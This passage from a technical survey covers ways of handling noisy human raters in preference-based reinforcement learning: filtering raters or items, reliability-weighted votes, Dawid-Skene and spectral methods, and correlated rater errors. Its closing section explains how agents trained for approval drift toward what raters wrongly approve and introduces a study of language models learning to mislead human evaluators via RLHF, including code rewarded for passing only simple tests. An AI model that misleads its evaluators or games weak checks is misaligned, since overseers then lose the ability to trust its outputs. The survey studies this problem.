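The filter greatly raised agreement but hardly changed the reward model. The last row shows how closely the model's ranking of 1,314 new translations matched a ranking by how much editing each would need to become the same as a human reference. The correlation rose by 0.015 with ratings and fell by 0.005 with pairs. The standard error of a single correlation on that many items is about 0.03, and Kreutzer and colleagues report no significance test for either change, so neither change is good evidence that filtering made a difference.

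They also used the reward model to train the translation system. Before this training, the system scored 27.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. It reached 28.1 both with the reward model from all sixteen raters and with the one from the eight they kept. They didn't report a run with the filtered pairs.

Averaging explains much of this. For $k$ raters whose agreement is $\alpha$, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of their average judgement, meaning the share of its variation that reflects what the raters have in common:

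$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

If every rater judged every translation, the average rating would have a reliability of 0.86 with all sixteen raters and 0.89 with the eight kept. For pairs, reliability would fall from 0.81 with fourteen raters to 0.76 with the five kept. Averaging would already remove most of the noise that the filter removed, and for pairs the filter also removed too many raters. The reward model changed in the same directions, but the changes are small enough to be chance.

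The training method also limited how much difference filtering could make. Because there were so few human ratings, the researchers added 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, and on average four in five training batches came from these. Filtering might matter more for a model that learns only from human ratings, or when each item has only one rating and the noise can't be averaged out.

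The kept raters on the pairs task had an average consistency of 0.73, but their agreement with one another was only 0.39. They seem to have been fairly sure of their own preferences but preferred different translations. A consistency filter cannot remove this disagreement, because each rater can be consistent while disagreeing with the others.

### Dropping items instead of raters

A project can instead keep all its raters and drop the items on which they disagree. This discards every rater's judgement of those items, which are mostly the close or confusing ones, so the reward model learns mainly from easy comparisons. Dropping a rater, by contrast, removes everything that person contributed, including correct labels and any knowledge the others lack.

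Kreutzer and colleagues also tried removing the items with the most varied judgements, while keeping at least 70% of the material. Agreement on ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.32, much less than when they dropped raters. Agreement on pairs rose from 0.24 to 0.35, almost as much as when they dropped nine of the fourteen raters. Much of the disagreement about pairs therefore seems to come from the pairs themselves. The hardest pairs to judge were similar translations that both contained errors.

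They give no results for a reward model trained on the remaining items, but a later study tested the same idea in simulation. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. More than 2,000 people took part, viewing pairs of clips and choosing the better example of the task. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label.

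In the first round, the figure had not yet learned anything about the three tasks, so the researchers used the same 200 pairs for all of them. They discarded 27 pairs because most people couldn't tell which clip was better. From the other 173, they trained one reward model on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on the 100 with the lowest, and others on 100 pairs chosen at random. The scores below are for the resulting agents, relative to a score of 1 for an agent trained on the true reward.

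| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the highest-agreement pairs was worse than training on random pairs in two tasks, and better by less than a standard deviation in the third. Training on the lowest-agreement pairs was worst in all three tasks, so agreement carries some information about a label's quality. Because only 173 pairs were available, the highest and lowest sets shared 27, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it would with separate sets.

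The majority of fifty votes is already quite reliable, which may be why the filter didn't help. If 60% of people would prefer one clip, a majority of fifty picks that clip about 92% of the time, so dropping the pair removes a label that is probably right. The filter also removes closely split pairs, because Metcalf and colleagues gave their lowest agreement scores to pairs on which people were evenly split. In the same first round, labels from people had trained better agents than labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Metcalf and colleagues think this was because people called some pairs a tie. If they are right, a filter that removes closely split pairs also removes part of what made the human labels useful.

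The comparison covers one round of labels on mostly random movement, so it is weak evidence about filtering later in training. But the later rounds give another reason not to treat agreement as a measure of quality. Agreement rose from poor to moderate over ten rounds of feedback and was highest in the last round. After that round, the agents trained by people fell behind those trained by the program. In the standing task, they averaged 0.61 over the rest of training, while the program's agents averaged 0.96.

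Item filters are still common. *Omni-Reward* removed 23% of samples because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific, then another 15% because raters disagreed. Removing samples with badly worded criteria is easier to defend, because a rater can't answer an unclear question correctly. Disagreement over a clear question may only mean that the two answers are about equally good, which a reward model should also learn.

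### When filtering changes the labels

Filtering raters can change which label the majority chooses, as well as how strongly people agree on it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, changed the majority's verdict (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of requests.

The details of the experiment give a different number from the headline figure. The researchers split the raters in half by consistency. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 out of 100 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the dataset as 150 requests, so 17 changes are 11.3%.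 Adding the 11 from the opposite filter gives 28, or 18.7%. The headline figure may combine the two filters, or it may use a smaller set of requests that the paper doesn't specify. Until that is clear, 17 in 150 is the safer figure for the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

Some of those changes might have happened with any smaller pool. Drawing from the less consistent half also changed 11 verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many would change with a random half. The dataset also makes changes more likely than usual, because it contains mostly borderline requests, and a small shift in the ratings changes the verdict on many of them. Li and colleagues chose these requests to study disagreement, and aimed for 64% of them to come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

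The way the researchers measured consistency matters even more. They had separate tests for repeated and reworded items, but the split used neither. For each rater and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, they computed a ratio:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that a person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme, so the measure may favour people who judge by topic over people who judge the request itself. Requests on the same theme can differ in how dangerous they are, because Li and colleagues built their dataset from requests that a language model had rewritten at every level from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who gives 90 to every request that mentions children and 20 to every request about privacy will look very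 consistent. A rater who reads each request closely might give 20 to a parent's question about online safety and 95 to a request for help with grooming, and would look inconsistent.

This would also fit the finding that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, since a person who reacts to an alarming topic would rate even mild requests about it as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that inconsistent raters are too permissive. We can't tell from the data which half is right, because the requests have no correct ratings to compare with.

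A 13-point difference between the halves puts the stricter half about 6.6 points above the average of everyone. With only the stricter half kept, a request with an average rating of 46 would move to about 53, and its label would probably change from "not harmful" to "harmful". The project could get much the same result by keeping every rater and lowering the line from 50 to about 43. The changed labels after filtering are therefore no more proof of better labels than a lower line would be.

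There is also no obvious cut-off, because the inconsistency ratios in PluriHarms are spread continuously, without a separate cluster of bad raters. A typical person's scores differed by at least 15 points on 37% of the pairs of similar requests, although some of those requests did differ in danger. A strict cut-off would therefore remove many ordinary people, and a less strict one would depend on a noisy measurement. For projects that repeat items, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even with 20, the consistency score of someone who gives the same answer 70% of the time has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

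Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Specialists could help test this by judging the 17 requests whose labels changed, without seeing either label. Researchers could also train one reward model on each set of labels and compare the models on requests that the specialists had judged. Kreutzer and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they checked their reward models against reference translations, and the large gain in agreement brought almost no gain in accuracy.

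## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Dropping a rater gives that person's votes a weight of 0 and leaves everyone else's at 1. With weights in between, a project can count a weak rater's votes less than a strong rater's instead of discarding them. If the weights are right and the raters' errors are independent, adding a rater never makes the weighted vote less accurate, so the project needs no cut-off for rater accuracy. But the right weights depend on each rater's accuracy, which the project has to estimate.

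### The best weights for known accuracies

Suppose clips $A$ and $B$ are equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. If a rater with accuracy $p$ votes for $A$, the odds in favour of $A$ grow by a factor of $p/(1-p)$. A vote for $B$ shrinks them by the same factor. When errors are independent these factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the most accurate rule gives each vote the weight

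$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and picks the clip with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

A rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. Two 65% raters have a combined weight of 1.24, which is too little to outvote the 80% rater, but three have a combined weight of 1.86, which is enough. For a group of one 80% rater and three 65% raters, the best rule is therefore to follow the 80% rater unless the other three all vote the other way. This rule is right 82.1% of the time, compared with 80% for the 80% rater alone and 76.9% for an equal vote of all four with ties broken by a coin flip.

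On close pairs, one label from the 80% rater is worth about four from a 65% rater on average, yet three 65% raters can outvote the 80% rater when all three agree. That happens only about a third of the time, and a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than three such votes usually provide.

A rater who is right 50% of the time has a weight of 0, and one who is right less often has a negative weight. A rater who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for $A$ counts as a vote for $B$ with weight 1.39, which makes them as useful as a rater who is right 80% of the time.

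| Accuracy | Log-odds weight | Twice the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.80 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.20 |

The last column gives a simpler weight that stays close to the log-odds except for very accurate or very inaccurate raters. On close pairs, where even a careful rater's vote is weak evidence, the best weights are proportional to each rater's edge. One label from each rater is then worth, in total, the sum of the squared edges.

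In the earlier example of fifty raters (fifteen at 80%, twenty at 70% and fifteen at 60%), that sum is 9.2 perfect labels, compared with 8.3 for the best equal vote, which left out the bottom fifteen. On obvious pairs, the weighted vote picks the wrong clip about 5 times in 10,000, and the best equal vote about 9 times. In the other example, where thirty-five of the fifty were barely better than guessing, weighting everyone gives 5.5 perfect labels and keeping the top fifteen gives 5.4. Weights therefore add fairly little when researchers already know where to put the cut-off. They help more when researchers don't know, because a poor cut-off can lose far more than the difference in these examples.

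### Weights from a short test

Log-odds weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated accuracy. In the earlier example, the rater who gets 75% of 40 checked items right has an estimated weight of 1.10, but the right weight could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.09. A rater who gets five out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, and would outvote everyone else on every pair.

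Berend and Kontorovich compare two remedies. One is to use the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight, which can never exceed 0.5. The other is to add some imaginary answers to each rater's record before computing the log-odds. If a rater got $k$ of $m$ checked items right, the weight is

$$\hat w = \log\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the imaginary right and wrong answers. In a project whose raters average 70%, sensible values might be $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$. A newcomer with five right out of five then gets $\log(12/3) = 1.39$, the weight of an 80% rater. One with two right out of five gets $\log(9/6) = 0.41$, the weight of a 60% rater. Where a cut-off would have removed the second newcomer, this formula keeps them at a low weight until there is more evidence.

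In Berend and Kontorovich's simulations with five voters, the plain log-odds did worse than the simple weight when there were few checked items. It needed about 13 items per voter to catch up in one experiment and about 60 in another, where accuracies were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The formula with imaginary answers was the best of the three throughout the second experiment, as expected, because its imaginary answers matched the way the simulation drew the accuracies. The simple weight is also fairly safe. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, with known accuracies, it raises the chance of a wrong decision by at most one sixteenth.

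### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a guess at each answer, usually the majority vote. It then alternates between scoring each rater against the current guesses and using those scores as weights to update the guesses. The guesses are probabilities, so if the weighted votes give a 72% chance that $A$ is better, a rater who chose $A$ gets credit for 0.72 of a right answer.

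As an example, three raters label the same large set of pairs. One is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 65% of the time. The raters err independently, and each is equally likely to err on every pair. The table shows the estimated accuracies after each pass.

| Pass | Strong rater | Each weaker rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (compared with the majority) | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| 2 | 82.2% | 71.7% |
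| 3 | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 68.6% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 68.1% |
| Final | 90.0% | 65.0% |

The first pass overestimates the weaker raters' reliability, because the majority often consists of the two of them. Later passes lower those estimates. After the fifth pass, the strong rater's weight is slightly more than the other two weights combined, so the best guess on every pair is the strong rater's answer. The resulting labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the majority vote.

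Dawid and Skene estimate separate error rates for each kind of item, which exposes raters like Ipeirotis's worker, who called nearly every website harmless. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) describes a weakness in their procedure. Each pass makes the estimates fit the answers at least as well as before, but the procedure can stop where no small change would improve the fit, even though a very different set of estimates would fit better. A poor first guess can therefore lead to poor final estimates.

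The recorded votes also always fit a mirror-image solution equally well, in which every correct answer is reversed and each rater's accuracy is $1-p$ instead of $p$. Choosing between the two solutions requires something beyond the votes, usually the assumption that most raters do better than chance.

### Checking raters against the agent's experience

In reinforcement learning, the agent may have evidence besides the raters' labels about which actions are good, because it also earns rewards from its environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses this evidence to estimate how accurate each rater is. It extends Advise, a method by Griffith and colleagues that turns one rater's "right" and "wrong" labels into the probability that an action is optimal. The extension handles several raters and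 estimates each one's accuracy, $C$, which the designer has to supply in the original method.

Let $\Delta_n(s,a)$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that rater $n$ has given to action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \prod_n C_n^{\Delta_n(s,a)} (1-C_n)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_n(s,j)}$$

where $\pi_R$ is the policy it has learned from the game's rewards alone. To see what the product does, compare two actions $a$ and $b$. The logarithm of the ratio of their products is

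$$\sum_n \left[\Delta_n(s,a) - \Delta_n(s,b)\right] \log\frac{C_n}{1-C_n}$$

This is a weighted vote with the same log-odds weights as before.

To estimate $C$ for one rater, the program looks at each action that the rater has labelled, with $h^+$ "right" labels and $h^-$ "wrong" ones. It computes the probability $P_1$ that the action is optimal, from the agent's own policy and the rater's labels, and then updates

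$$C \leftarrow \frac{P_1 h^+ + (1-P_1)h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

For example, a rater might have called an action right three times and wrong once. If $P_1$ is 0.9, the estimate from this action is $(2.7 + 0.1)/4 = 0.70$. If $P_1$ is 0.2, it is $(0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35$. The program repeats the two calculations until the results stop changing, then averages the final estimate into the rater's overall score. Actions count for more when they have more labels, and when the agent has learned larger values for the situation. Older evidence gradually loses weight, so the score can track changes in a rater's accuracy.

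Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a small Pac-Man game with a five-by-five grid. The agent gained 500 points for clearing the food and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 if a ghost caught it and 1 for each step. Eight simulated raters had accuracies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each responded to about a fifth of the agent's actions. Averaged over 200 training runs, the estimate of each rater's accuracy converged to the true value. The agent learned faster than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed every rater had an accuracy of 0.8.

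These eight raters make equal weights look especially bad, because three are wrong more often than right and cancel much of what the others contribute. Few real groups would have such a mixture. On close pairs, an equal vote of all eight would be worth only 0.08 perfect labels, while the best weighted vote would be worth 1.76.

With a single rater, accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 gave very similar results when the program could estimate the rater's accuracy, because it could reverse labels that were mostly wrong. When the program instead assumed an accuracy of 0.8 for every rater, raters with other accuracies severely harmed the results. It treated random guesses as evidence and trusted labels that were mostly wrong.

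This method checks raters against the agent's own experience, so it can detect an unreliable rater who works alone or a group that is mostly wrong. It needs informative rewards that match what people want. In Find Treasure, where most steps earn the same −1, the agent's early experience would provide little evidence of who judges well. A rater who correctly penalises behaviour that the game rewards would also look unreliable. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that when a rater scores low, the project's managers should check the reward function and the rest of the set-up as well as the rater.

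### Trust scores in MTIRL

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, designed a system for games with too few rewards to serve as a check. Raters call each action good or bad, and the system combines their answers into one reward. Each rater has a trust score that rises when the rater sides with the combined answer and falls otherwise. With the usual starting value of one half, the score is

$$P = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha + \beta + 2}$$

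where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the evidence for and against the rater. This amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, so a new rater starts at 0.5.

The amount of evidence depends on how clear the combined answer is. If the system gives "good" a probability of 0.9 and "bad" 0.1, it adds the difference, 0.8, to $\alpha$ for each rater who said "good" and to $\beta$ for each who said "bad". A split of 0.55 to 0.45 adds only 0.1, which would move a new rater's trust score from 0.50 to about 0.52 or 0.48. The system gets these probabilities by blending the log-odds rule with a vote weighted directly by trust scores. It relies mainly on the vote while it has little evidence about the raters, and shifts towards the log-odds rule as evidence accumulates. Berend and Kontorovich's results on small numbers of checked items support this order.

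In the main test, fifty simulated raters each answered about a tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues varied the raters' average accuracy from 51% to 100% and how much accuracy differed between raters. The blend gave the most accurate answers in almost every setting. Voting did slightly better only when all raters had the same accuracy and it was below 75%, since there were no real differences for the trust scores to measure. About half of the 900 comparisons with other methods were statistically significant, so in many settings the advantage was small or absent.

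They also tested whether the system should ask again about doubtful answers. Five simulated raters trained an agent to cross a grid of 100 squares without falling off a cliff. One version asked about each action once and kept the answer, another asked every time the agent acted, and a third was more likely to ask again the less certain its stored answer was. When average accuracy was between 55% and 90%, the third version produced routes closest to the best one. It needed slightly more answers than the first version and about a tenth as many as the second.

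Repeated questions probably helped so much because the simulated raters answered independently each time. A person who misread a situation once may give the same wrong answer again, and the system would count it as new evidence. Asking different people about the doubtful cases would avoid this problem.

### Weights from the pattern of agreement

The method of Parisi and colleagues estimates accuracies directly from how often each pair of raters agrees. Write each vote as +1 or −1 and suppose the two answers are equally common. If two raters have edges $e_i$ and $e_j$ and make independent errors, the covariance between their votes is

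$$q_{ij} = e_i e_j$$

The covariance is the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. In the example with one rater at 90% and two at 65%, the strong rater agrees with each of the others on 62% of pairs, so those covariances are 0.24. The weaker two agree with each other on 54.5%, for a covariance of 0.09. These three numbers determine the strong rater's edge:

$$e_1^2 = \frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}} = \frac{0.24 \times 0.24}{0.09} = 0.64$$

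The edge is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. An edge of −0.8 is also a solution, so the method must assume that most raters do better than chance.

A larger group has many such equations, and sampling error keeps them from agreeing exactly. Parisi and colleagues put the covariances in a table with a row and a column for each rater. Without sampling error, each entry off the diagonal is the product of two raters' edges. The diagonal shows only how much each rater's votes vary, so they replace it with values inferred from the other cells. The leading eigenvector of the completed table, the list of numbers whose products best reproduce it, is then proportional to the edges, and the method uses those numbers as weights. The method has no alternating steps, so it can't get stuck before reaching a solution. They also found it a better starting point than majority voting for the Dawid-Skene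 procedure.

Weights proportional to the edge underweight very accurate raters. A rater who is 95% accurate can outvote four who are 65% accurate under log-odds weights, by a total weight of 2.94 to 2.48, but loses to them under edge weights, by 0.9 to 1.2.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied these weights to pairwise preferences in reinforcement learning. It used a Bradley-Terry formula to simulate each rater's choices between clips of a walking robot, with a random degree of carefulness and some accidental slips. Most of the error rates were between 15% and 40%, roughly matching the 12–37% that an earlier study found in people. The paper compared the weighted labels with those from an equal vote across 100 random groups of 7 raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15.

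The weighted labels were more accurate in about 90% of the groups, usually by up to 4 percentage points. The gain was larger in groups whose members differed more. In nearly all groups, the weighted labels were also more accurate than the best individual rater's labels.

A gain of 2 points is small but useful. If it raised label accuracy from 90% to 92%, one label on a close pair would be about 10% more useful. Chhan and colleagues argue that the benefit compounds during training, because a better reward model leads to better behaviour and more useful clips for the next round. They trained agents with two groups of fifteen simulated raters. In one group, weighting improved the labels by about 4 points. The weighted labels produced better agents in all three tasks, and in two of the tasks these agents came close to those trained on perfect labels. In the other group, weighted and unweighted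 labels were about equally accurate, and the agents differed much less. These results fit the argument, but they come from only two groups, and each is an average of six runs out of ten because the researchers removed the two best and the two worst.

The method also needs many labels, because every rater has to label every pair. Fifteen people could instead label fifteen different pairs, which may improve the reward model more than one very reliable label would. Chhan and colleagues compared two ways of combining fifteen labels, so their results don't show whether collecting fifteen labels per pair is worthwhile.

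Ji and Chen had all fifty of their reward models score every pair, which produced the complete table that the method needs, but they gave each model an equal vote. Testing spectral weights on their recordings would take little work because it would need no new ratings.

### Weighting inside the loss

A project can also estimate each rater's reliability while it fits the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe the usual approach, which adds a rationality parameter $\beta_j$ for rater $j$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

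$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j\left[r_\theta(A) - r_\theta(B)\right]}}$$

With a reward gap of 1, a rater with $\beta = 2$ picks the better clip 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. The rewards and all the $\beta_j$ are fitted together. When the model scores two clips equally, a label from the first rater pushes their scores apart four times as strongly as a label from the second. Either one $\beta_j$ or their average must be held fixed, because doubling every $\beta_j$ and halving every reward would give the same predictions.

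This formula describes a different weakness from a constant error rate. A rater with $\beta = 0.5$ has trouble with small differences but picks the better clip 88% of the time when the gap is 4. A rater who makes a careless error 20% of the time picks it at most 80% of the time, however well they detect small differences. A model that includes only one of these parameters will misestimate the reliability of raters whose errors are mainly of the other kind.

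Fitting reliability inside the loss makes it possible to compare raters who haven't labeled the same items, because everyone's choices are fitted with one set of reward scores. But the reliability estimates then depend on the reward model, which may be wrong early in training, and a rater who disagrees with a wrong model will seem unreliable.

The usual version also gives each rater a single $\beta$ for all types of question. The rater in the earlier example, who was right about everything except clips of a locked door, would get a high $\beta$ that also applied to those clips. Liu and colleagues point to newer models in which $\beta$ varies with the type of question or with facts about the rater. These models could reduce the rater's influence on the locked-door clips if they treat such clips as a separate type and other raters have judged enough of them.

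*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme that multiplies each rater's loss by a reliability score. The score combines several measures of consistency, such as whether the rater gives the same answer when asked again later or when the options are reordered. A project can average the measures or use the lowest one, in which case a single bad result is enough to reduce the rater's influence.

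Multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score changes how much that rater counts, but not what the model assumes about their mistakes. If every rater reverses 20% of their labels at random and has a score of 0.6, the equal scores have no effect on the best fit, and a true reward gap of 1 still shrinks to 0.57. A rationality parameter or an explicit error rate can correct for this shrinkage. A score based on consistency also gives full weight to a rater who consistently applies the wrong standard.

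### A test with human labels for language models

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested reliability weights on human labels. For each pair, raters could answer that the first was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. The researchers used the Dawid-Skene procedure to estimate how often each rater gave each answer, depending on which answer was correct. They then chose the most probable answer for each pair and discarded the pair if that answer was a tie.

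The remaining pairs get weights that depend on how strongly the raters agree, with more reliable raters counting for more. If five equally reliable raters judge a pair under the researchers' default settings, a unanimous vote gives it a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote gives 0.64 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.51, so disputed pairs still have a good deal of influence.

They used the labels to train two language models, Llama and Qwen, with DPO, SimPO and IPO. All three methods train the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, so the experiment tests the labels and weights but gives only indirect evidence about reward models. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, after correcting for length. Each cell gives the percentage without the reliability method, then with it. Before this training, Llama scored 30.3% and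 Qwen 49.1%.

| Dataset | Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

All twelve scores rose, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On a second test, Arena-Hard, ten of the twelve scores rose and two fell by about a point or less. But the largest gains came from SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had gone badly. On this measure, Qwen scored lower after training on HelpSteer2 than before it, with or without the reliability method, though the drop was smaller with it.

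MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, but HelpSteer2 does not, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in HelpSteer2's list of ratings as a rater, as if the first rating on every item came from one person, the second from another, and so on up to six. The six positions had estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70 and differed in how generous their ratings were. The researchers take this as evidence that the positions contain useful information. But if each position mixes ratings from many people, its estimated reliability can't show which person is reliable. The way the dataset's creators ordered the ratings could also have produced the differences.

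The improvements on HelpSteer2 may therefore have come mostly from removing and down-weighting disputed pairs. The method discarded 29% of pairs as ties on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with 12% on each dataset under an equal vote.

Further tests with DPO and Llama on MultiPref help separate the effects of the method's parts. Without the agreement weights, the score was 37.5%, so most of the rise from 35.6% to 38.3% came from the Dawid-Skene labels and the removal of pairs based on them. Agreement weights without those labels reached only 35.8%. Removing the pairs that raters felt least confident about gave 36.1%, so a simple confidence filter doesn't explain the whole gain. A more direct comparison would remove the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest votes when all raters count equally. If that scored as well, estimating rater reliability would have added nothing.

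### Shared assumptions and evidence from people

All of these methods work best when raters make independent errors. The formulas treat each vote as separate evidence, so if two raters always make the same mistake, both their weights count toward it. Methods that learn only from the raters' answers also need raters who are right more often than wrong to be the majority or hold most of the total weight. Without that assumption, the answers fit equally well if every label is reversed and the reliable raters are treated as unreliable. A small set of reliable reference answers can remove this requirement by showing which of the two solutions is true.

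The spectral method compares raters on items they have both labeled, so it cannot work when raters label different items. Even a moderate overlap may be too small. With 100 shared pairs, the estimated covariance between two raters has a standard error of about 0.10, while the true value for two raters who are each 65% accurate is only 0.09. In a large group, errors in the individual covariances partly cancel, but a small group would need many hundreds of shared pairs for stable weights. No two raters in the GUIDE study judged the same clip, so neither the spectral method nor the Dawid-Skene procedure would work on their raw ratings.

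A single score also can't reflect changes in a rater's skill over time or between tasks. A rater who tires after five minutes gets a score that is too low for the start of the session and too high for the end. Gradually giving older answers less weight, as Yamagata and colleagues do, helps with slow changes, but it makes the score noisier because each estimate relies on less data.

Yamagata and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Chhan and colleagues all used simulated raters in their experiments. In the first two, the raters made independent errors at a fixed rate, so the results mainly show that the methods work when their assumptions hold. Chhan and colleagues' raters were a little more realistic because they all made more mistakes on close pairs, so their errors were not strictly independent, but the weighted vote still usually performed better. In a separate simulation, the weights also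 identified a minority of raters who were rewarding a different goal.

Huang and colleagues used real human labels but had no correct answers, so they could measure only the trained language models. Metcalf and colleagues collected fifty people's judgements on each pair of clips and knew the true reward, so data like theirs would allow a direct test of the weighted labels. If the records identify the raters and each person judged enough pairs, researchers could estimate weights from the votes alone, then count how often the weighted label and the equally weighted vote each match the true reward.

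## When raters share an error or want different things

Adding raters brings a vote closer to the right answer only if their errors are independent and they all want the same thing from the agent. If everyone misreads a clip in the same way, adding raters only makes the wrong label look more certain. If raters want different behaviour, a label can be right for one group and wrong for another, and careful raters may be scored as careless.

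### Why fifty raters can count for fewer than ten

Suppose each of $n$ raters gives a rating whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the summed errors has $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average rating:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}$$

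More raters shrink the second term but not the first. Since the average of $m$ independent raters has variance $\sigma^2/m$, the $n$ correlated raters are worth

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$.

| Error correlation $r$ | Worth of 15 raters | Worth of 50 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 50 | None |
| 0.01 | 13.2 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 20 |
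| 0.1 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from fifteen raters to fifty adds the equivalent of about two independent people.

The accuracy of a majority vote has a similar ceiling. Suppose each rater is right 85% of the time on most pairs, but only 35% of the time on the 10% of pairs that contain something misleading. Each rater's overall accuracy is then 80%. Fifteen independent raters with that accuracy would reach the right majority on 99.6% of pairs, but fifteen raters who share this weakness reach it on only 91%. Fifty such raters do slightly worse, at 90%, because a larger group is less likely to get a misleading pair right by luck.

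Weighting raters by reliability doesn't help here. The spectral method infers accuracy from how often raters agree, so it would count these raters' shared mistakes as agreement and overestimate their accuracy. It would estimate each rater's accuracy at about 84% and weight them all equally.

### What makes raters err together

Raters often make the same mistake because they all see the same incomplete view. If a camera films a robot hand from the front, a hand hovering between the camera and a ball can appear to be holding the ball. Everyone who watches the clip will probably call it a success, so adding a second camera would help far more than adding a second rater.

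Text can similarly mislead raters when a wrong answer is fluent and includes invented evidence. Raters who don't check the evidence can judge only the style, and most people respond to style in much the same way.

Some tasks are also too hard for the raters. People who can't follow a complicated program may run a few simple tests on it instead, and a program that fails only on unusual inputs will pass nearly everyone's tests.

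Errors concentrated on the same difficult items harm a reward model more than scattered ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on the HH-RLHF preference data after reversing 30% of the labels. One reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, and on 23% when they were on the clearest pairs. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, changed its preference on 44% of pairs.

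### Raters misled by a trained model

Training can make shared errors more common, because an agent trained to win approval will move towards whatever raters wrongly approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

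They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

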